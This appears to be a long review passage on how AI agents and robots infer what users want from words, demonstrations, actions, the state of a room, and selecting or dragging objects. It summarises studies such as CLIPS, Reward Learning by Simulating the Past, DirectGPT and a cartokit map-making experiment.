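In chess, castling moves the king two squares towards a rook and the rook to the king's other side. The move takes seconds to demonstrate, but it is legal only if neither piece has moved before, no pieces stand between them, and the king is not in check and does not pass through an attacked square. A beginner who watches a hundred legal examples never sees what would have made one illegal, whereas a single sentence can state all the conditions.

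The table compares what a user can tell an agent about a web page with what a gesture or example conveys without words.

| What the user wants to convey | In words | By showing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Don't touch the grey boxes" | Leaving the boxes alone can look like not having reached them |
| Condition | "If the title needs two lines, use smaller type" | One small title does not reveal why it is small |
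| Absent or future thing | "Do the same to any box I add next week" | There is nothing to point at or edit yet |
| Reason | "People can't read this on a phone" | The agent has to guess it from the circumstances |
| How far to generalise | "Every box on this page, but no other page" | A few examples fit many different scopes |
| Exact position | "A little left of the centre" | Dragging the box puts it in the right place |
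| Shape | "A sort of lopsided oval" | A drawing gives the outline |
| Manner | "Open quickly, then slow down" | A hand movement gives the path and the timing |
| Thing without a name | "The fourth grey box in the second row" | Clicking the box identifies it |

Words can also give an exact position, as coordinates, but few users know the coordinates they want. With a demonstration, learners can sometimes infer from the circumstances which parts matter. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment in which infants watched an adult turn on a light by touching it with her head. When the adult got the infant's attention first, infants copied the head movement more often if her hands were free than if they were holding a blanket around her. When her hands were occupied, she had an obvious reason to use her head, so the infants could ignore the head movement.

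A few words can also change how far people generalise from the same action. In another study they discuss, an adult placed a block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds who heard "Look, watch this" before the action tried harder afterwards to pick up paperclips with other blocks, which were not magnetic. The phrase didn't mention magnets, but the children apparently took the action as a lesson about blocks of that kind.

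The obvious remedy is to combine showing and telling. El Alaoui and colleagues propose that agents should remember a demonstration, so that a user can later ask for "the same path, but slower". The user can then change the speed in words without demonstrating the path again.

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to robots and semi-autonomous cars. When a driver corrects a car's steering to the left, the correction gives the car an exact movement to learn from but doesn't show whether the driver wanted more room on the right or prefers the left lane. QuickLAP uses a language model to infer from the driver's remarks which features of the situation matter, and interprets the correction accordingly. In simulations, its error in learning what people wanted was over 70% lower than with physical corrections alone or with simpler ways of combining them with words.

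### Demonstrations and instructions for AI agents

The most direct test with users compared demonstration with prompting for agents that operate a web browser. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records a person doing a task and turns the recording into a diagram of smaller tasks, each with its own agent. Twelve people did three web tasks with Alloy, with a single agent that took typed prompts, and with a tool for assembling the steps by hand. Alloy captured what people wanted and how they preferred to do it better than either alternative. People liked demonstration best for exploratory tasks whose goals they had not fully spelled out, such as planning a trip.

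The study does not isolate the effect of demonstrating, because Alloy also gave people a diagram they could check and edit, and it used several agents while the prompted alternative used one. The study also had only twelve participants, too few to show how large the advantage is in general.

In the researchers' example, Alice demonstrates how she compares phones by looking up a model's specifications and then searching for reviews. Neither step depends on the other, but she had to do one first, so her demonstration could not show that the order was unimportant. Alloy links the steps in the order she used, and Alice corrects this by editing the diagram so that they run at the same time. To reuse the procedure for a different task, she describes the new requirements in words.

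Alloy's diagram also groups clicks and keystrokes into larger steps. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) concludes that agents do better with a demonstration organised into a hierarchy than with a flat log of actions.

A demonstration from another occasion may not show exactly where objects are now. *JustRUA* (2026) gave a two-armed robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra an example of someone else's successful attempt at each task, either as 16 pictures or as a text record of movements and outcomes. Over 42 attempts, the robot dropped 26 objects without an example, 20 with pictures and 17 with text. Its arms collided six times without an example and never with one. But it closed its gripper on nothing 47 times without an example, 50 times with pictures and 53 with text. The example came from a different attempt, so the robot still had to work out where each object was.

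Language models have traditionally been better at applying a rule than discovering one. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested them on arithmetic with altered rules, and most did better when given only the rule than when given only 512 examples. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 83.7% with the rule alone and 87.7% with the examples alone. However, few users will provide 512 examples.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculated how many examples a description can replace. Their task is to predict a number from five inputs, each multiplied by an unknown weight. An example gives the inputs and a slightly noisy result. A description gives an estimate of the weights, and closer estimates have a higher precision, *c*. When little else is known, a description that certainly applies is worth about *c* + *d* + 1 examples, where *d* is the number of weights.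 With five weights and a precision of 100, that is 106 examples.

A description is worth far less if it might belong to a different task. With a 10% chance of that, the same description is worth only 4.7 examples. The expected squared error in this setting is 50 with no information, 0.05 with a description that certainly applies, and about 9.5 with the 10% risk. Making the description more precise barely reduces the 9.5, because nothing in the description shows whether it is the right one.

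Examples can show whether a doubtful description fits. After 100 examples, a good predictor can usually tell, so the description is worth another 83.5 examples. Nguyen and colleagues found that language models made too little use of very precise descriptions when they answered immediately, and that most came close to the ideal when they could reason first. The three models tested with reasoning on doubtful descriptions also relied less on a description when the examples contradicted it. A user who pastes in last year's instructions can therefore add a few recent examples in case the instructions are out of date.

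## Inferring goals from a person's moves and from the state of a room

An agent can learn what someone wants from actions that nobody meant as a demonstration. A person who asks for "the key" while walking towards a red door probably wants the key that opens it. Researchers often model this kind of inference with Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a probability for each goal the person might have, called the prior. It then works out how likely the person would be to say and do what it observed if they had that goal, and multiplies the two:

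P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words, actions | goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the updated probabilities, called posteriors, which add up to 1.

### A step towards the red door

Suppose a person wants one of two gems, one behind a red door and one behind a blue door, and the agent considers them equally likely. The person says "pass me the key". The words fit both goals equally well, so they leave the probabilities at 0.5 each. The person then steps towards the red door. Someone who wants the gem behind the red door would take that step with probability 0.8, and someone who wants the other gem would take it with probability 0.2, perhaps to get round a wall. The posterior for the red door is

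(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

But people also move for reasons unrelated to their request. Suppose the step had an even chance of being unrelated, and that an unrelated step goes towards the red door half the time, whichever gem the person wants. The probability of the step is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 for one goal and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the other, so the posterior falls to 0.65.

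Now suppose the agent wrongly treats the step as a deliberate hint, much as a robot may mistake an ordinary player for a teacher. It might assign the step a probability of 0.99 if the goal is the red door and 0.01 if it is the blue one, which raises the posterior for the red door to 0.99. If half of all such steps are unrelated to the goal, the agent will fetch the wrong key about 35 times in 100, though its posterior implies only one error in 100.

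Models usually calculate numbers like 0.8 from the assumption that people tend to act efficiently but sometimes don't. A common version, the Boltzmann model, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(−*β* × cost), where *β* measures how reliably the person picks the cheapest action. If the person can step towards either door, and a step the wrong way costs two extra moves (one out and one back), the probability of stepping the right way is

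1 / (1 + exp(−2*β*)).

This is 0.5 when *β* is 0, 0.8 when *β* is about 0.7, and 0.99 when *β* is about 2.3. An agent that overestimates how efficiently people move therefore becomes overconfident in the same way as one that assumes every step is a hint.

Language models can weigh this sort of evidence without anyone writing down the probabilities. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which someone stacks blocks. After seeing one action that fitted all the candidate goals, the model rated them equally likely. After seeing someone put block A on block S and block C on block A, it picked the goal with that stack. These are individual examples, so they don't show how reliably the model judges evidence.

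### Combining words and moves

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that makes inferences like the one about the red door, and tests it in a puzzle game called Doors, Keys & Gems. A person and a robot share a grid with walls, locked doors and coloured keys, and each key opens doors of its own colour. The person wants one of four gems but doesn't say which. After watching the person make some moves and hearing one instruction, the robot can help by fetching keys or unlocking doors.

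CLIPS works in five steps:

1. For each gem, it plans how the person and the robot could reach it efficiently together.
2. It assumes that the person has such a joint plan in mind and follows it approximately, as in the Boltzmann model.
3. It treats an instruction as a short summary of the plan, which mentions only a few of the important actions to come. A language model estimates how likely the person's sentence is as a way of expressing those actions.
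4. It updates the probability of each gem by Bayes' rule, using both the moves and the words.
5. It chooses the robot action with the lowest expected cost, weighting each gem by its probability.

Because an instruction is only a summary, the robot may do more than the person asked. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, so CLIPS fetches both. The last step also lets it help before it is sure of the goal. When someone asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it unlocks the one that leads to both the blue gem and the green gem.

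CLIPS updates its beliefs about the person's goal based on the person's actions, but not on the robot's. If the robot treated its own behaviour as part of the person's plan, it might conclude from not having moved yet that the person wanted a gem that required no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with versions of it that used only the words or only the moves, and with GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They used 30 gem puzzles and 25 problems in a simulated home. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the person's true goal.

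| | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and moves (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – |
| People | 0.67 | – |

Guessing at random among four gems would score 0.25, so the moves alone were almost useless in the puzzles. They helped considerably when combined with words. For example, a few steps to the left may fit three of the gems and a request for a yellow key may fit two, but only one may fit both. No method could score 1, because some puzzles do not contain enough information to identify the gem.

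In the household problems, the state of the room can also show how many items the person wants. In one problem, the person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The instruction doesn't give a number, but the plates make it clear that the robot should bring three of each.

CLIPS's judgements were also close to people's. In a study, 100 people each judged 15 gem puzzles. CLIPS's judgements correlated with their average ratings at 0.93 for which gem the person wanted and 0.96 for how to help. The typical participant's ratings correlated less closely with the average, at 0.85 and 0.87.

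This is good evidence that observers combine words and moves in roughly this way, but weaker evidence that the system would work with real users. The researchers wrote the puzzles themselves, basing them on how people had communicated in exploratory studies, and they measured how much the robot helped by pairing it with a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes. CLIPS also has to consider every possible goal one by one and cannot ask questions.

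### Language models as goal guessers

Later systems use language models so that people don't have to list the possible goals by hand. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) builds on CLIPS by using a language model to generate possible goals and estimate how likely each action would be given each goal. *AutoToM* (2025) does something similar, and also covers beliefs about what other people believe. Both still use Bayes' rule to combine the estimates.

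Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, left out the explicit Bayesian calculation and gave language models puzzles from the same game. They wrote 20 scenarios using 16 of the earlier layouts, and 52 students each worked through ten of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model and the students identified the person's goal.

| | Briefing with two worked puzzles | Seven worked examples with reasoning, plus extra rules |
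|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | – |

Saad and colleagues conclude that the two better models can match people, but the models did considerably worse than the students when given only the briefing the students received. In the extra rules, the researchers told the models to infer the gem from the person's movement, the instruction and the layout, but making that inference is much of what the test was meant to measure. With 20 scenarios, one puzzle accounts for the difference between 80% and 85%. All three models were old by the end of 2026, and newer ones may need less prompting.

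People found some of these inferences hard too. In one case, one red key was within reach and another was locked behind a blue door. When the person said "Can you go get the red key?" while walking towards a blue key, only 56% worked out the goal.

When the evidence leaves a goal uncertain, the agent can ask. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, designed a cooking robot that decides when a question is worth the interruption. The person states a loose preference, such as "something healthy", and begins to cook. A language model suggests dishes that fit both the preference and the actions so far, with a probability *p* for each. The robot measures its uncertainty as the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, and asks a question if

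*H* > *C* × log *n*,

where *n* is the number of candidate dishes and *C* is the cost of interrupting. The cost is highest just after a question and then falls, so that the robot doesn't pester the cook.

In the example with two doors, *H* / log *n* is 0.93 when the posterior is 0.65, 0.72 when it is 0.8, and 0.08 when it is 0.99. If *C* is 0.8, only the agent that allows for unrelated steps asks which key the person wants. An agent that treats a step as stronger evidence than it is is therefore more likely to be wrong and less likely to ask.

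Ghose and colleagues tested the robot in 967 simulated cooking sessions, in which it had no list of possible recipes.

| | Robot's best guess was right | Unnecessary steps per session |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given only the words | 56% | 13.1 |
| Actions only | 50% | 11.8 |
| Words and actions, no questions | 58% | 4.9 |
| Words and actions, with questions | 75% | 4.1 |

Combining words and actions greatly reduced unnecessary steps, though the combined system also planned ahead and the words-only model did not. The combination hardly improved the accuracy of the robot's best guess. Asking roughly two questions per session did improve it, and a larger language model raised it to 79%.

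The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, but Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with real people. In one, a person who wanted "something quick" began making a smoothie. The robot inferred the right kind of dish but started blending too early, while there were still ingredients to fetch.

### What people leave unbroken

A robot that has just arrived in a room has not seen anyone act there, but it can see the results of what people did. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot enters it. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room. If she didn't mind breaking it, she would probably have broken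 it already.

To make this precise, the robot considers everything that could have happened before it arrived. For each set of preferences Alice might have, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the room as it is now:

P(state | preferences) = Σ P(past | preferences), summed over every past that ends in that state.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room three times, and each time she could walk through the vase or take an equally short route around it. If she doesn't care about the vase, it has a 1/2 chance of surviving each crossing, so the probability that it is still intact is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. If she cares a great deal, that probability is close to 1. A robot that started out undecided and found the vase intact would believe that she cares with probability 1 / (1 + 1/8) = 8/9. The figure would be 2/3 after one crossing and over 99.9% after ten.

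By the same reasoning, the robot cannot infer preferences that have no effect on the room's state. If walking on a carpet leaves no mark, for example, the room looks the same whether or not Alice avoids carpets.

The researchers' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, searches for the preferences that best explain the state. It represents them as a reward function, which gives every situation a score. The robot then adds this score to the score for carrying out its instruction and tries to maximise the total. In the test, the robot went around the vase to reach the purple door.

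A general rule against changing things could also spare the vase, but it isn't enough in another test environment, where a toy train stops after ten time steps unless someone gives it a new battery. When the robot arrives, the train is running and one of the two original batteries is left. The robot's instruction again mentions only the purple door. Two existing methods, which penalised a robot for changing its surroundings or for doing things it could not undo, treated using the last battery as damage and let the train stop. The new algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and its robot delivered the battery.

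But the robot also inferred that Alice disliked having batteries around. Someone who wants to use up batteries and someone who wants the train to run would leave almost the same room, so the robot could not tell the two apart. It did the right thing here because both motives lead to the same action. If the train had been unplugged for good, the inferred dislike of batteries might have led the robot to throw the last one away.

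### Simulating the past backwards

Shah and colleagues could add up every possible past because their rooms were tiny grids. They also told the robot how its world worked and which features might matter. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, adapted the idea to simulated bodies with moving joints, for which no one could list all the pasts. Their version samples some of them:

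1. It starts from the observed state and uses a neural network to simulate backwards, producing a plausible past.
2. From the beginning of that past, it simulates forwards, acting as a person would who had the preferences it currently attributes to them.
3. It compares the two simulations and adjusts the preferences to make them more alike.

For example, if the robot currently believes that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase will be intact in the backward simulation but broken in the forward one. The adjustment then lowers the score for broken vases.

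Lindner and colleagues gave the algorithm a single snapshot of a simulated two-legged runner, called the cheetah, balancing on its front leg. The snapshot included the speed of each joint. From this, the algorithm learned to make the cheetah balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over.

Reconstructing the past was often unnecessary for simpler skills. When a simulated cheetah had to learn to run backwards from one snapshot, the full algorithm averaged 5,730 points, while a method that only tried to stay similar to the snapshot averaged 12,443. A cheetah trained on the true objective scored 13,361. The simpler method did well because a snapshot of a body moving fast already shows most of what the task requires. However, it failed to reproduce balancing, and the researchers found it hard to train networks that simulated the past accurately.

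### Treating everything as a choice

Instructions, footsteps and tidy rooms look like very different kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat them all as choices that a person makes, often without thinking of them as choices. To interpret one, a robot needs to know which options the person had and which behaviour each option stands for. The researchers call the link between options and behaviour the grounding function, *ψ*. If *r* scores how good a behaviour is for the person, then the probability of choosing option *c* is

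P(*c* | *r*) = exp(*β* × *r*(*ψ*(*c*))) / Σ exp(*β* × *r*(*ψ*(*c*′))),

where the sum covers every option *c*′ that the person had. This is the Boltzmann model again, with rewards in place of costs. When an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

| What the robot observes | What else the person could have chosen | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
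| A spoken instruction | Other instructions | The behaviours that fit the words |
| A demonstrated route | Other routes | The route itself |
| Someone switching the robot off | Leaving it on | Stopping there, or carrying on as before |
| The state of a room | Other states of the room | The pasts that could have produced it |

Considering what else a person could have said rules out interpretations that are technically correct but silly. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so, so they probably want it to carry on and keep dry.

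CLIPS fits this scheme well, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it as applying the scheme to people who cooperate. The work on rooms fits less exactly, because Jeon and colleagues average the rewards of all the pasts that lead to a state before calculating the state's probability, while Shah and colleagues calculate the probability of each past and add them up. The two methods give similar but not identical results.

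Jeon and colleagues also distinguish information that people communicate on purpose from information they leak. Their example of a leak is shoes lined up at the entrance. Someone made the effort to line them up, so that person presumably likes them that way, even though they weren't doing it to inform a robot. In the terms used for human conversation, the shoes are a symptom and an instruction is a signal. The formula can handle both if the robot has the right options and a suitable *β* for each.

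To combine several pieces of evidence, the robot multiplies their probabilities. This assumes that, once the person's preferences are fixed, no piece of evidence makes another more likely. If the person takes two steps towards the red door, multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the red door is the goal and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it isn't, so the posterior for the red door is 0.94. But steps are often related. If there is an even chance that both steps are part of the same unrelated errand, the posterior falls to 0.75.

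The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had, since it never sees them listed. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Suppose a person always takes the paved path, and the robot concludes that they want to protect the carpet on the other route. If a locked gate blocks that route, the person would take the paved path whatever they thought of the carpet, so the robot has learned nothing about whether they care about it.

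### When the state of a room misleads

Lindner and colleagues show that a robot cannot always tell from a room how its owner would like it to be. In their example, Bob's room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. A tidy room was not really among his options, so the mess is poor evidence that he likes it. Limited skill causes the same problem, since someone who can't reach the top shelf will leave it empty whether or not they want it that way.

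Shah and colleagues tested what happens when the robot is wrong about how much time Alice has had. In one environment, she has picked two apples and put them in a basket. If the robot assumes she has had 100 time steps, it infers that she doesn't much want apples, since she could have picked many more. Overestimating the time did less harm to inferences about what to avoid, because a vase that has apparently survived for longer is, if anything, stronger evidence that someone has taken care of it. Without knowing how much time people have had, a robot can therefore infer what to leave alone more reliably than which jobs need doing.

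The robot must also know that people caused what it sees. Shah and colleagues give the counterexample of oxygen, which people want in the atmosphere but did not put there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. Household robots are unlikely to run into this problem, but they will often work in rooms that several people have shaped. If one flatmate sorts books by author and the other by colour, the shelf may end up in an order that neither wants. The algorithms in both papers assume that a single person produced the state. An agent that works in the same place every day will also find some of its own work there. If it formatted a document yesterday and the user hasn't looked at it since, the formatting isn't evidence of the user's taste. The agent needs to exclude its own actions from the evidence, as CLIPS does.

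In most of these tests the robot also knew what the room was like before Alice did anything. This matters because the two apples are not evidence that she wants apples if they were already in the basket. When Shah and colleagues gave the robot no information about the starting state, it inferred a weaker preference for apples but still picked them.

Knowing the starting state can also make a robot behave worse. In another room, the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. A robot that knew where she had started correctly inferred that the intact vase was no evidence of her preferences, then walked through the vase, which was on its own route. A robot that didn't know where she had started considered routes that passed the vase, mistakenly concluded that she had avoided breaking it, and went around. It is safer for a robot to avoid breaking things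 even when it has no evidence that anyone cares about them.

Some of this inference is easier in digital workspaces, which hold information that a photograph of a living room doesn't. An agent that finds a document in 11-point type can check whether that is the program's default, and a version history may show who changed what and when. Tools that predict what a developer intends from recent edits also use such records.

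Finally, people may no longer want a room kept as it is. A table laid for last night's guests may need clearing tonight. Shah and colleagues' method explains the present state of the room by assuming that Alice likes it, so the preferences it infers tend to favour leaving everything alone, while an instruction usually asks for a change. The robot adds a score for the inferred preferences to a score for the instruction, and the researchers had to adjust how much weight the instruction received, because the robot might do nothing if the weight was too low or break the vase if it was too high. The researchers suggest separating what Alice was trying to achieve from what she was careful to preserve, or having the robot tell her about the conflict and ask.

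### Rooms and workspaces in recent systems

Newer household robots mostly rely on a language model's general knowledge of how people organise things, without simulating the past. *OMAR* (Kreis, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that puts an unfamiliar item on a shelf without being told where it belongs. A multimodal model describes each object's contents and packaging, whether it is edible and which way up it is. The system combines views from several angles into a map, and a language model works out how the shelf is organised and ranks the possible places. A bottle of mustard could go with the other bottles or the other condiments, depending on how the items on the shelf are already grouped.

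In the researchers' tests, the robot's choices fitted the shelf's organisation better than those of systems that considered only geometry or saw the shelf from one angle. The results show that the robot can continue a pattern, but not that the owner wants that pattern. A shelf that someone filled in a hurry therefore raises the same problem as Bob's room.

*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) points out that systems that learn from partly arranged rooms also generally assume that every object belongs in the room, and decide only where it should go. A robot using such a system might put an empty carton on a shelf when its owner had meant to throw it away.

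An object may also be out of place because someone is using it. *HINT-Plan* (2026) describes a robot that watches a person's activity in a simulated home and predicts what they will do next. When the robot puts misplaced things away, it tries to avoid items and places the person is likely to need. The person's moves help it interpret the state of the room. The 2019 and 2021 algorithms could not use moves this way because their only input was the state of the room.

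A request may make sense only given the state of the room. In *TaskGround* (2026), someone tells a household robot that a storm is getting worse and rain is coming into the office. The sentence doesn't name an action. If the office has an open window, the robot should probably close it, but it has to find the window first.

CLIPS could see the whole board, whereas an agent working with software usually has to decide what to look at. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents discover constraints that a user hasn't mentioned. Each of its 205 scenarios begins with a simple request in a simulated environment, which the agent can explore to find the missing constraint. The constraint might concern someone's privacy or an action with disastrous consequences. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios in February 2026, but newer models have since appeared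 and may do better.

*AURA* (2026) describes an agent that, before using any tools, estimates the gap between what the user literally asked and what they probably need to know. It uses this estimate to decide how much of the environment to inspect.

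## Selecting and dragging instead of describing

An agent that has to inspect a room or a folder to work out what a request means must guess a lot. The user can reduce this guessing by selecting the object first or dragging it to where it should go. Acting on a visible object instead of describing the change in words is called direct manipulation. On a screen, it also avoids most of the errors people make when they point across a room, because the software tracks the cursor's exact position.

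Researchers combined pointing with speech long before language models existed. *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes a room at MIT where a user with a position sensor on one wrist sat facing a wall-sized screen and moved coloured shapes by talking and pointing. When the user said "put that there", the software used the cursor's position at the word "that" to identify the shape and its position at "there" to set the new location. The system could ask the user about ambiguous input (Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen, *Put-that-there*). Bolt described a demonstration and did not test it on users.

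In a mid-1990s experiment, eighteen people chose houses on a map and updated it, while a hidden assistant played the part of the software. They averaged 278 seconds and 0.61 errors per set of tasks with speech alone, compared with 249 seconds and 0.39 errors with speech and a pen. In about half of all the errors, people misplaced something relative to a street or landmark, often by saying "east" for "west". With a pen, they could circle an area and say "open space" instead of describing where it was.

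Bolt's system had only a handful of commands, and its shapes came in three sizes, so "make that smaller" left little to interpret. A language model accepts any request, so selecting an object still identifies it but leaves far more possibilities for what the user wants done to it.

### Selecting text, code and shapes for a language model

*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2024) is an interface that lets people select and drag things as well as type when they prompt a language model. A user can select a word, a piece of code or a shape in a drawing and type a short prompt such as "synonym", which applies only to the selection. They can also type "add a circle like this" and drop an existing circle onto the word "this". Earlier prompts become buttons that people can reuse, and an undo button reverses the last change.

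When the user selects a phrase, the software prompts the model to rewrite only that phrase. The model also receives the surrounding text, with a gap where the phrase was. The software puts the reply into the gap, so the rest of the text cannot change, whatever the model returns. When the user instead drops a phrase into the prompt, the model receives the whole passage and can change any part of it. The phrase has a unique marker around it because the same words may occur twice.

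Twelve people edited prose, JavaScript code and simple drawings with DirectGPT and with a replica of ChatGPT. Both used gpt-3.5-turbo, a model long outdated by the end of 2026. For each kind of material, they had three local edits to make, such as replacing five words with synonyms, and one edit that affected everything, such as turning a drawing upside down. They had three minutes for each task.

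| Average per task | DirectGPT | ChatGPT replica |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 56 seconds | 117 seconds |
| Number of prompts | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Words per prompt | 5.8 | 20.0 |
| Tasks that reached the time limit | 8% | 35% |
| Closeness to the target, by the user's own rating (1 to 5) | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Masson and colleagues also report that people were 25% more successful with DirectGPT. That figure appears to come from the last row, so it measures how well people thought they had done.

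Excluding time spent waiting for the model, DirectGPT saved 78 seconds per task on prose, 34 on drawings and 27 on code. For code, people's ratings of their results hardly differed between the two interfaces. Several of them explained that code is easy to refer to in words, since anyone who can program can write "the first inner for loop". In prose they had to count paragraphs and occurrences of a word. Similarly, in the puzzle experiments, a shared view helped most with pieces that were hard to name.

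One of the drawings was a smiley face whose eyes and nose were all black circles. When people typed "remove the nose", the model often removed the eyes as well. Selecting the nose rules out that mistake.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of selecting, because DirectGPT also had an undo button, reusable prompts and a document that stayed in one place while it changed. Selection probably accounted for much of the advantage, though, since 68% of the prompts people wrote with DirectGPT applied to a selection. Participants could also see the target result throughout, so they always knew which change they wanted. For edits to the whole document, they all typed a prompt without selecting anything. Newer models misinterpret fewer descriptions, which would reduce the difference in errors, but users still have to write those descriptions.

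Selections in DirectGPT can also cause mistakes, because when anything is selected, a prompt applies only to the selection. If a user forgets that a sentence is selected and asks for the future tense throughout, only that sentence will change. The prompt box shows how many elements the prompt will affect, so the user has a chance to notice.

Another problem is that the feedback can be misleading. While the model works, pulsing marks the objects that the user selected or dropped into the prompt, so that the user can stop the model if it has the wrong ones. But the software marks these objects without interpreting what the prompt says about them. If the user types "turn all circles blue except" and drops in one circle, that circle pulses, although it is the only one that should not change.

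### Making maps with menus, prompts or both

DirectGPT users still had to write a prompt or reuse one for every change. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they can make the same changes without a prompt. They used cartokit, a tool for making interactive maps. The user picks map types, colours and sizes from menus and sliders, and cartokit writes the program that draws the map. The researchers added a box for typed requests, which GPT-5 translates into the same kinds of edits as the menus produce.

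Eighteen people took part, 12 of them professional data journalists. Half were experienced JavaScript programmers and half were near-beginners. Each tried to reproduce three maps from *The Washington Post*, one with the original cartokit, one with the extended version and one with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also ran on GPT-5. They had 30 minutes for each map, and the researchers balanced the order of the tools and which tool was paired with which map.

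| | Menus only | Menus and prompts | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Median time | 5m17s | 7m11s | Over 30 minutes (estimate) |
| Average workload, by the user's own rating (0 to 20) | 4.3 | 4.9 | 10.0 |

When the researchers compared each person's times across tools, people were typically 11 minutes faster with menus and prompts than with Copilot. They were about four minutes slower with both than with menus only, but the 95% confidence interval runs from two minutes faster to seven and a half minutes slower, so the study does not establish that adding prompts slowed people down.

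The comparison with Copilot is seriously confounded because both versions of cartokit allow only valid edits to a map, whereas Copilot can write any code. More than half of the participants at some point received a program from Copilot that displayed nothing. Near-beginners then had little information to work with and mostly told Copilot that the map wasn't showing. Cartokit's restrictions ruled out such failures, whether people typed or clicked. The results therefore combine the effect of how people gave instructions with the effect of allowing only valid edits. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed a fourth tool, in which people could only type and their prompts could produce only valid map edits.

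Copilot's results also depend on when the sessions were held, which was from August 2025 onward. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues gave the same three tasks to Claude Code, a programming agent, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It finished two of the maps from the written task description alone, in about 7 and 12 minutes, and the third in about 21 minutes after one of the researchers had corrected it twice. Those times exclude writing the description, but the results still suggest that many of the failures with Copilot came from the tool rather than from having to use words.

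The participants may also have been unusually comfortable with menus. All 18 had used mapping or graphics software, while only 11 had programmed with a language model. But people who used language models more often were not noticeably more likely to finish when using Copilot, so inexperience with prompting probably isn't the whole explanation.

Limiting what a prompt changes may remain difficult even with better models. One participant used Copilot to make a map of power plants, with larger symbols for larger plants, and then asked for a different colour for each type of plant. Copilot added the colours but removed the size differences. After a prompt like this, the person has to check the rest of the map, even if the model is usually right. They would not have to after using a colour menu, because it changes only the colours.

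### What people still used words for

People using the version with both menus and prompts made 2,946 edits, only 181 (6.14%) of them through prompts. Fourteen of the 18 people started with the menus, and some never typed a prompt. The usual explanation was that they already knew how to make the change by hand, so describing it would have been an unnecessary step.

The 6.14% share reflects how well this model worked as well as which channel people preferred, and it would probably have been higher with a more reliable model. Ten people stopped using prompts after a failure or a response that took too long, some after a single failure.

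When people did use prompts, it was often for repetitive work. Setting the thresholds of a colour scale by hand took six to nine entries. One participant instead asked for thresholds at "integer values in 10 percentage-point increments moving away from zero", leaving the model to fill in the numbers. Others styled one layer of the map using the menus, then asked the model to make a second layer match, allowing for differences in the data.

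People also used words when they couldn't find what they wanted in the menus. One near-beginner wanted to colour power plants by energy source, but under the current settings the menu listed only numerical properties. The participant asked how to show each plant's power source, and GPT-5 made the three edits this required. In the free exploration after each reproduction task, several people asked for things that weren't in the menus, such as combining two sets of data, though they didn't always expect these requests to work.

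Some prompts led to misunderstandings, which people did not always catch. One person asked the model to style the 2020 election layer like the 2024 one. Three settings still differed, but the participant saw from the map that something was wrong and fixed it with the menus. Another asked for a map coloured by the Democratic lead. The model coloured it by total votes, and the participant didn't notice because the map looked plausible. When people had only menus, none worried that an edit had gone too far or not far enough, since they had made every edit themselves.

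The menus helped people find out how the model had interpreted their requests. One participant asked for the data in "increments of 0.25", saw the map change and looked at the menus to find out why. The model had switched the layer to equal intervals, and the participant guessed that the word "increment" had caused the switch. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the menus gave evidence of the model's interpretation that was easier to read than the generated code and more specific than the map.

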